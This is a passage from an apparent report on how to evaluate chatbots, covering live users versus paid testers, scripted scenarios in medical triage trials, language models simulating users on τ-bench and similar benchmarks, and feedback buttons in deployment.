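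Not all live users have a pressing need either. Many people try a new system out of curiosity, which is a weak reason to continue. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied 30,000 conversations with TWIZ, an assistant on Amazon's Alexa that guides people through recipes and household repairs. Only 56% of users selected a task. Users usually ended the session after one or two replies in which the system failed to understand them. The researchers had removed conversations of fewer than three turns, so the data leave out the people who gave up fastest.

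### Newer comparisons

Later studies seldom tested the same systems with both recruited testers and people who needed the service. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) came close. Its organisers paid Mechanical Turk workers to chat with the competing text chatbots, and also invited unpaid volunteers to do so through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. But they asked the volunteers to chat in much the same way as the workers, so the volunteers weren't trying to solve a problem of their own. Comparing the two groups would therefore reveal more about the effects of payment and recruitment than about those of need.

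Ferreira and colleagues compared TWIZ's live users with Wizard of Tasks, a crowdsourced collection of conversations about similar tasks.

| | Live users | Crowdsourced conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 2.9 | 12.8 |
| Complex actions, such as asking questions or replacing an ingredient | 8.8% | 47.5% |
| Uncooperative behaviour, such as irrelevant or offensive requests | About 17% | Mostly absent |

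The differences are very large, but not all of them are due to who took part. The crowdsourced conversations did not involve TWIZ, and about two thirds of all turns in the live conversations were screen touches, which suited simple steps such as moving to the next instruction. The comparison is a good reason not to use crowdsourced conversations to estimate what live users will ask for, but it doesn't show how TWIZ would have performed with testers.

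In the same study, three annotators read 100 of the live conversations and rated them from the user's point of view. After the researchers reduced the ratings to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The annotators were also stricter by about 0.3 points, giving an average of 2.7 out of 5. The users' average for these conversations was 3.0, because the sample contained 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5. Ferreira and colleagues instead compare the annotators' 2.7 with 3.4, the users' average for all rated conversations, which overstates the difference as 0.7 points.

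Users of text chatbots can be uncooperative too. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in 2022, and crowdworkers later judged 31% of the messages people had sent it to be bad, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Testers paid to have a sensible conversation have less reason to write such messages. A test with cooperative people will miss differences in how well chatbots handle bad messages.

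### Which differences apply to text chatbots

The explanation that Black and colleagues favour applies mostly to speech. Background noise such as a crying baby doesn't change what a customer types, and word error rates, poor phone lines and speaking speed have no direct equivalent in a text chat. Current speech recognisers are also much better than those of 2010. We therefore can't use the size of the reversal in Pittsburgh to estimate how often testers and live users would disagree about two text chatbots.

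Surroundings still matter in other ways. A customer may be typing with one hand on a train, or may leave the chat for ten minutes and forget what the chatbot asked. Either situation could favour a chatbot that asks one short question at a time, though for a different reason than may have favoured SYS4.

Paid testers may be more patient than customers, which matters for text as much as for speech. Suppose a phone company compares two chatbots. Chatbot A asks six careful questions before it explains a charge, while chatbot B guesses after two. Paid testers may answer all six questions and find A more accurate. But if many customers leave after the third question, B could resolve more complaints.

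Recruited testers pursue goals they were given rather than their own, which is probably the most serious problem with using them to evaluate text. A tester with an invented bill knows that it contains a mistake, and the instructions may say which line to dispute. A real customer may write only "why is it so high", may have misread the bill, or may be angry about something the chatbot can't change. The customer also knows things that the tester doesn't, such as what a shop assistant promised last month. Chatbots that handle a clearly stated problem equally well may differ greatly in how well they find out what a customer's problem is.

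## Designed situations in which participants act out real use

In a designed situation, recruited testers work on a problem that isn't their own, but researchers can write it so that testers have to work out nearly as much as a real user would. How far the results apply to real users depends heavily on how researchers write the task.

### Building the situation

Researchers first have to choose which user need participants will act out. The phone company might choose a bill that charges twice for the same call, because that mistake is easy to explain. If most of its customers complain about charges that are correct but confusing, the company would learn little about how the chatbots handle those complaints. *Injecting realism into simulated work tasks* proposes analysing large samples of real requests, in its case for books, and writing tasks that reflect what people ask for and how often.

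Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) found in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* that the choice of test cases can change which system ranks first. They studied symptom checkers, apps that advise people whether to see a doctor. Researchers often test these apps on a set of 45 short cases written by clinicians. One describes a woman with "worsening dyspnea", whereas a patient would probably say that she was short of breath. Kopka and colleagues instead randomly selected 45 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, using quotas that matched the mix of symptoms people enter into such apps. Two doctors then decided how urgent each case was.

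Symptom checkers judged the urgency correctly for 67.8% of the real posts, compared with 48.9% of the clinicians' cases. Among 12 apps, Drugs.com's fell from first place on the clinicians' cases to joint seventh on the real posts, while Everyday Health's rose from joint last to joint third. Updates to the apps may explain some of this, because the results for the clinicians' cases came from an earlier study. That doesn't apply to the five language models, which the researchers tested on both sets at the same time. Llama 2 rose from last place to second, but the models' scores on the real posts were so close that chance could explain the new order.

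Even these posts are not fully representative. Kopka and colleagues reasonably left out any that gave too little detail to judge, such as a single sentence about foot pain, but a chatbot also has to respond to people who say too little.

The next step is to write the brief, the text that tells participants what has happened to them. For the phone company, it might read: "You got back last week from ten days in Spain. You normally pay £28 a month, but this bill is for £61. The money leaves your account on Friday." Participants would also get a picture of the bill. They would know what a customer knows, including some irrelevant facts, but they wouldn't be told which line is wrong.

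The brief should also avoid giving participants words to copy. If it mentions a "roaming charge", many of them will type "roaming charge", and the company won't find out whether the chatbot understands someone who writes "why is it so high". Ai and colleagues gave their students maps and pictures for this reason.

Participants also need a reason to make an effort. Kopka and colleagues paid laypeople a basic fee plus 2 US cents for every case they judged correctly. A bonus like this rewards careful reading, but it can't reproduce the emotions of real use, such as fear about a symptom or anger about a bill.

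Finally, researchers have to define success before the test begins. The phone company could ask its billing staff to agree on the correct refund, then count a conversation as successful only if the participant ends up requesting that amount. Asking participants whether the problem was solved would not be enough, since some would wrongly believe it was.

### Borlund's simulated work task situations

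Researchers who study search systems have developed this method in detail. The standard test in their field uses fixed sets of documents and requests, and a list of which documents are relevant to each request. It involves no users, so it can't show how people change their searches as they learn more. *The development of a method for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval* (Borlund and Ingwersen, 1997) proposed giving real users a "simulated work task situation".

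A simulated work task situation is a short cover story about a situation in which someone would need to search for information. It describes the source of the need, its context and the problem to be solved, but participants decide for themselves what they want to know. They judge each document on whether it would help in that situation. Borlund (2013), in *Interactive Information Retrieval*, gives an example for university students who will soon graduate and look for a job in industry. They want to know how employment there is changing and what qualifications employers will expect. Researchers can add an "indicative request", which suggests something to search for, such as areas of growth and decline.

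Researchers can compare people and systems because everyone gets the same story. Each person interprets it differently, so their searches vary somewhat as they would in real life. Borlund sets six requirements, and she and Ingwersen tested several of them.

| Requirement | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor the story to the participants | They should be able to imagine themselves in it and find it interesting | People treated the best-tailored story most like a need of their own |
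| Decide whether to add an indicative request | It can help people get started | It did not affect how people searched, though 29% said it made a difference to them |
| Include participants' own needs as well | They provide a baseline for the invented ones | Tests found no difference in how people treated the two |
| Vary the order of the tasks | People learn the system, and their standards shift | The order affected how people judged relevance |
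| Run a pilot | Problems with the story come to light early | Practical experience only |
| Publish the story | Readers can judge how realistic it is | None |

Tailoring limits who can take part, because a single story can't suit people who have little in common. However, *The IIR evaluation model* (Borlund, 2003) reports that an interesting topic can partly make up for a situation that participants find hard to relate to.

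Borlund (2000), in *Experimental components for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems*, compared people's searches for their own needs with searches for simulated ones. It found no difference, and its main conclusion is that invented needs can replace real ones. But not finding a difference doesn't prove there is none, and a later experiment did find one. Wang and Shah (2022), in *Authentic versus synthetic*, had 36 undergraduates complete one task of their own and one simulated task in a laboratory, and another of each remotely. Both the laboratory setting and the simulated tasks changed how students used the pages they found, including how long they stayed on a page and how many they opened. The students' first queries changed less.

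If chatbots are similar, designed situations may be better for predicting how people start a conversation than how long they persist with it. That would fit the difference in patience between recruited testers and live callers on the Pittsburgh bus line.

Including participants' own needs is therefore a valuable check. *A study of the use of simulated work task situations* (Borlund, 2016) reviewed 67 publications and found that researchers often neglected this requirement and often did not tailor the stories to participants. The phone company could easily meet the requirement by asking each tester to bring a recent bill and one question about it. Medical researchers can't do the same when they simulate a condition the volunteers don't have, such as a brain haemorrhage.

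### A trial of medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used designed situations to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific in the autumn of 2024, paid them £2.25 each and asked them to act as though they were at home with the symptoms.

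Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenario also describes his studies, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. After pilot studies, the researchers rewrote the scenarios to address the participant as "you". Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

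The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

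The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
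| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition much less often than the models alone, and less often than the control group, which did so in a little under half of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right action. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

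Bean and colleagues write on their project's website that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this claim for identifying conditions but not for deciding what to do, because the chatbots made no detectable difference to those decisions.

The trial also shows that adding people can change a comparison between systems. When tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. When participants used the models, the published test statistics imply that both groups scored within about two points of the control group and at most about three points apart. GPT-4o's lead therefore shrank by at least 12 points, or about three standard errors if every answer is treated as independent. Treating the answers as independent probably overstates the precision, because there were only ten scenarios. Still, a health service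 that chose GPT-4o for its accuracy when tested alone would have expected an advantage that these participants did not get.

### Where the correct answers were lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, and in about 69% when they talked to a participant. Participants named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The drop from the conversation to the final answer was therefore larger than the drop from the whole scenario to the conversation.

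To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

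Omitting one word could greatly change the advice participants received. Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that it had come on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding on the brain. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to that person and rest in a dark room to the other.

The models made some of the mistakes themselves. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. Participants sometimes recovered from such errors. For example, one steered Llama 3 back to the right explanation for kidney pain.

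The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One participant trusted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

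The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. It did not penalise wrong conditions, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants gave short ones. Someone who correctly chose an ambulance because they suspected a brain haemorrhage had little reason to list three other possibilities, even though the question asked for all relevant conditions. The results for choosing the right action don't have this problem, and they show a smaller gap between models and participants.

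In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) left out the conversation to study only how people use advice. They gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 cases based on real patients' posts and asked how urgent it was. Participants then saw advice the researchers had already obtained from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and answered again. A correct final decision earned a bonus of €0.06.

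The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The researchers had entered the complete case into ChatGPT themselves, so poorly written questions from participants can't explain its result. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some complained of generic answers or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. The shares of correct decisions aren't comparable with those from the British trial, where people chose from five actions instead of three.

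Together, the two experiments show that simplifying a designed situation with ready-made advice makes it easier to compare how people respond to two systems, but hides any difference in how well the systems draw out missing information.

### The same trial with simulated users

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It then discussed each scenario with each of the three chatbots ten times, giving 300 conversations.

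| | Simulated users | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated users did better and varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right action either all ten times or never.

A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy in each scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. For the right action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict where people would struggle.

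These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The slope for Llama 3 and the right action, for example, has a margin of error of 0.31. The experiment also used a single model and a single set of instructions, which did not require the simulated patient to forget or misjudge anything. In this experiment, the simulation was a poor substitute for people, but evidence on other simulated users is more varied.

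The models' scores on exam questions did not predict the participants' results either. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

### From scripted symptoms to real patients

Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, objects in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that none of the participants had the symptoms they asked about. People may use a chatbot differently when their own health is at stake.

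Real patients might do better or worse than these participants. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without checking a text, can answer follow-up questions that no scenario covers, and has a strong reason to keep asking. But the participants had a complete and accurate description that they could consult or copy. A real patient may not have noticed that their neck is stiff, or may be too frightened or in too much pain to describe it well. We therefore can't tell from the trial how often real patients would get the wrong idea from a chatbot.

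Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a real emergency. They chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in these scenarios. That order is reasonable for medicine, where a wrong answer can kill. A phone company can usually refund customers for its errors, so it could move to live users much sooner.

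Later accounts can omit this limitation. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the trial as showing what happened once users "conveyed their own problem" to the models, although doctors had written the problems for them.

The other main objection is that the models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the tested model, and that current ones answer health questions much better and are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean also told the newspaper that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write a perfect description. More follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, when participants left out important symptoms, but would not necessarily reduce the second, when people had to choose between good and bad suggestions.

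Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether people using them will benefit. Testing newer models without human users can't settle this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 with single messages, which by design leaves out the back-and-forth in which the British participants lost much of the models' accuracy. The 2024 percentages should not be applied to current chatbots, but there is still reason to test with people, because even a better model can receive an incomplete description or give advice that someone misreads.

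### Patient actors

Medical schools examine students in more tightly controlled designed situations. They train actors, known as standardised patients, to present the same case in the same way to every student. An actor learns an opening complaint, what to volunteer, what to reveal only if asked, and how to answer questions that the script doesn't cover. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move between several such cases, with a fixed time for each, and examiners mark every student against the same checklist.

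Researchers can use the same method to compare chatbots with doctors or with each other. For example, researchers tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with patient actors before trying it with real patients. If an actor with the student's headache mentions its sudden onset only when asked how it began, every chatbot has the same chance to get that detail. An untrained participant might mention it to one chatbot but not to another, which adds noise to the comparison.

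Because the script's author decides what the patient forgets, researchers can't use actors to discover what ordinary people leave out. Actors also know their case thoroughly, and after many repetitions they may answer more clearly than someone who is confused or in pain. Training them takes time. Two actors may also play the same patient differently, so researchers should have each actor talk to every chatbot.

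The phone company could train a few actors to play the customer back from Spain, who mentions the trip only if the chatbot asks about recent changes in phone use. This would let the company compare precisely how well the two chatbots ask questions. It would still need untrained testers, or customers with bills of their own, to find out how many people would leave out the trip and how many would understand the explanation they got.

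## Language models standing in for users and evaluators

Researchers use "simulated" for two different things. In a designed situation, they invent the problem, but real people work on it. In other studies, a language model replaces the people, writing the user's messages and sometimes also rating the system afterwards. The output of a model-simulated user is a prediction of what people would do or think, so researchers need to check it against data from people. In the medical chatbot trial, for example, simulated patients did much better than the human participants.

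Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define a user simulator as a model that determines the user's next action from the task, the system, information about the user and what has happened so far. Simulators are cheap, and researchers can rerun the same test whenever they change the system. People can't repeat a test in the same way because they learn from the first attempt. Researchers can also use simulators to test a system that isn't ready for the public.

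### The same customer-service tasks with people and with models

The most thorough comparison of human and simulated users uses τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent handles airline bookings or shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions such as to return an air purifier. The agent can look up and change records within the company's rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people covered the same 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

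They combined the results into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

*USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6*

D1 to D4 compare behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or express uncertainty about things, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is:

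*100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)*

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite expressions, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from its success rates with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the difference between the two rates at each level, and averaged the sizes of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. Eval measures how closely a model's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations.

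| Customer | Style (D1) | Information (D2) | Clarification (D3) | Reactions (D4) | Outcomes | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
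| UserLM-8B, trained to imitate users | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. The index weights every component equally, which may not suit a particular use. GPT-4o's writing was very unlike a customer's, but it came close to the human score for outcomes, so it may be a better choice than its index indicates for someone who only wants to estimate a success rate.

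The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the human took eight. This kind of cooperation probably makes the agent's job easier.

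The four simulators trained specifically to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, so a lower success rate isn't by itself a sign of realism. "Success" means passing τ-bench's automatic check of the final records, but people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful.

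Simulated ratings were mostly too favourable. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. Training might improve such ratings. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators rated 909 tutoring and writing conversations, and their ratings correlated better with people's than prompted models' ratings did.

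The human baseline came from paid workers in the United States who acted out needs they didn't have, and the researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which someone seemed to play the part badly. A USI of 76.0 therefore measures how closely a simulator resembles fairly conscientious recruited testers. Real customers, who may be less cooperative, could differ from the simulators even more. The workers also talked to only one agent, so the study can't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly.

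### Rankings, individuals and groups

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's rankings of language models with those of a model simulating them. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's background and stated values. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models, its combined rankings put them in the same order as people's did. When it read the participants' conversations instead, it swapped the top two models, which people had also found hard to separate.

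GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It picked a participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time after its own conversations and 40.1% after reading the participant's, compared with 25% for guessing. People's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so inconsistent human answers explain only part of the shortfall. A simulator may therefore help to find the most popular of a few clearly different systems, but it can't show which customers would prefer another one.

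An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the phone company tested its two chatbots with different simulators, the simulators alone could produce a gap this large, and the company could mistake it for a difference between the chatbots.

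Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people for 18 of these tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the difference may be chance, since five runs give a rough estimate and the researchers used those same runs to sort the tasks. But the errors went in both directions, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct them.

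The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single simulated success rate would have hidden that the agent served the second group worse.

### Making simulators behave more like people

A simulator that sounds natural may still behave like only one kind of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the mix of behaviours among real and simulated users. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into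 500 clusters. They measured how differently real and simulated conversations were spread across the clusters, scoring no difference as 0.

Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. It reproduced behaviour such as asking for alternatives, but it rarely wrote tersely, and it thanked and greeted the assistant too often. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap only to 0.226. The simulators talked to a different assistant than the real users did, which may account for some of the gap.

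A good score on this measure did not guarantee a good score in customer service. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, scored 0.247 for coding, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its USI for customer service was only 46.9. Researchers therefore need to check a simulator on the kind of task they plan to use it for.

Telling a simulator to behave more naturally may not work. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty too often, and its USI on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

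*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Its simulator plays someone searching for information over several messages. By default, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while humans wrote 12.8. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

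A classifier distinguished the default simulator's messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.88. The AUC stayed at about 0.85 or higher when the researchers tried handwritten instructions, automatic prompt rewriting and examples of human messages, even when the simulated messages had the right length. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on human messages and on those of its own messages that the classifier scored as most human. The AUC for this model was 0.45, so the classifier could no longer distinguish its messages from those written by people.

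Fine-tuning the simulator also made the evaluation more accurate. In one collection of searches, the human queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's queries. An evaluation using the default simulator would therefore have missed most of the search system's failures. In an easier collection, neither simulator showed a detectable bias.

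Fine-tuning did not affect how AutoSim ranked search systems. Its rankings already agreed fairly well with official human judgements, even without a persona, because they depended on the model's ability to recognise relevant passages. In one of the three years tested, the rankings were less reliable for systems of similar quality. The "real users" in this study were the organisers of a research competition, who wrote the messages for it. Fine-tuning closed the gap between AutoSim's messages and theirs, which may differ from those of ordinary searchers.

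Fine-tuning helped less with simulated school pupils. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what pupils had written to their maths tutors. A simple prompt produced the right kind of reply, such as an answer or a question, 50% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so 68% of the time. However, none of the fine-tuned models reproduced pupils' mistakes more than about 8% of the time.

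### Changing the system can change the simulated user

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that using a chatbot can change a simulated user's background, though it doesn't change a real person's. A prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the whole conversation. The same prompt may produce a serious athlete if a chatbot health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone who rarely exercises if the coach is less technical. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

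Simulated users can drift from their assigned roles during a conversation, which biases a comparison between chatbots in the same way as an uneven mix of phone and desktop users. Suppose chatbot A's technical language leads more of its simulated beginners to act like experts, and experts rate every chatbot more harshly. Chatbot B can then appear better even though neither experts nor beginners prefer it. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the mix of experts and beginners changes after assignment.

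Researchers can detect drift by asking simulated users about things the system shouldn't affect. Lin and colleagues had simulated users discuss a book or film with an agent that spoke either well or badly of it, then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics. With several models, the answers differed between the two versions of the agent. Specifying more of the user's characteristics in the prompt often reduced the drift, especially when those characteristics were related to the topic. In a separate survey experiment, adding general details such as income and education initially increased drift for some models.

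Simulators can also fail to react to a difference that matters to people. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated replies with real ones in conversations where a chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges more like people did, but pushed back too often overall. A company using Luna to compare a blunt chatbot with an agreeable one could miss much of the difference customers would notice.

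### Matching the check to the use

Even a simulator that scores well for realism can be unsuitable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as changing the user's goal or making it stop early. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six. None detected that the simulator favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but they had designed these checks in response to the gaps in the existing ones, so other faults might still go undetected.

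How much human evidence a simulator needs depends on what researchers want to use it for.

| Use | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults early | Cooperative simulators miss faults that terse or confused users would trigger | Read the conversation to confirm a fault, and don't treat a clean result as proof that there are none |
| Discarding weak versions | Similar systems may be in the wrong order | Have people compare the remaining versions and a few rejected ones |
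| Estimating a success rate | The estimate may be too high or too low | Have people do some of the same tasks, both easy and hard |
| Replacing ratings | Ratings may be too favourable or favour one system | Have people rate a sample of conversations from every system |
| Measuring the effect of a change | User drift, or no reaction to the change | Ask about fixed characteristics in both conditions, and test the same change with people |

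Early screening is the safest use of simulated users because mistakes do little harm and people test the system later. The phone company could run 20 versions of its chatbot through hundreds of simulated billing disputes overnight, fix the obvious faults and keep the best three. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend following such broad comparisons with a smaller human test that covers every type of task, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. If the company wants to make a claim about its customers, the people in that smaller test should be customers with their own bills.

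## Judgements collected from people during real use

Once the phone company puts a chatbot on its website, customers judge it as they use it to deal with their own bills. A few click a thumbs-down button. Most never rate anything, but their behaviour is also evidence. They may leave halfway through, ring the call centre an hour later, or accept the charge and pay. The company could collect this evidence in five ways, each of which misses different people.

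| Method | Who responds | Who stays silent | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Users who feel strongly enough to click | Nearly everyone else | Which groups of users click, and which model answered them |
| Votes between two answers | People who like comparing chatbots | People who leave without voting or never visit | The questions visitors ask and the models on offer |
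| Acceptance or editing of drafts | Staff who open the draft | Staff who ignore drafts or send them unread | Workload, and how easy the screen makes it to accept |
| Outcomes after use | Everyone the company can trace | People who switch company or give up | Prices, policies and other sources of help |
| Randomised product test | Everyone assigned to a version, through their behaviour | People who never open the chat | An update to one version during the test |

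Changes in ratings can be harder to explain in live use than in a laboratory, where researchers usually know what changed between two sessions. Suppose the chatbot's average rating falls from 4.1 in June to 3.8 in August. The chatbot may have got worse, but the company may also have raised its roaming prices, moved the rating question, or started answering easy questions on a help page, so that only hard ones reach the chatbot. The company can check these explanations only if it stored the topic, screen design and model version with every rating.

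### Feedback buttons

Companies use feedback buttons widely but often distrust the results. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, and six doubted the value of simple signals such as thumbs and stars. One of them worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Some teams add a menu of likely complaints. Another interviewee had watched users react with delight when a system did something only roughly related to what they asked, which the engineers considered a bug.

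In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied thumb ratings of answers from a system inside the health records of an academic medical centre. Clinicians and other staff can ask it, for example, to summarise a patient's cardiac history. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they used it 74,729 times and clicked a thumb button 1,196 times (1.6%). After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and deliberate tests, 878 rated answers remained.

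| Rated answers | Number | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 33.3% |
| From physicians | 346 | 32.9% |
| From registered nurses | 189 | 31.7% |
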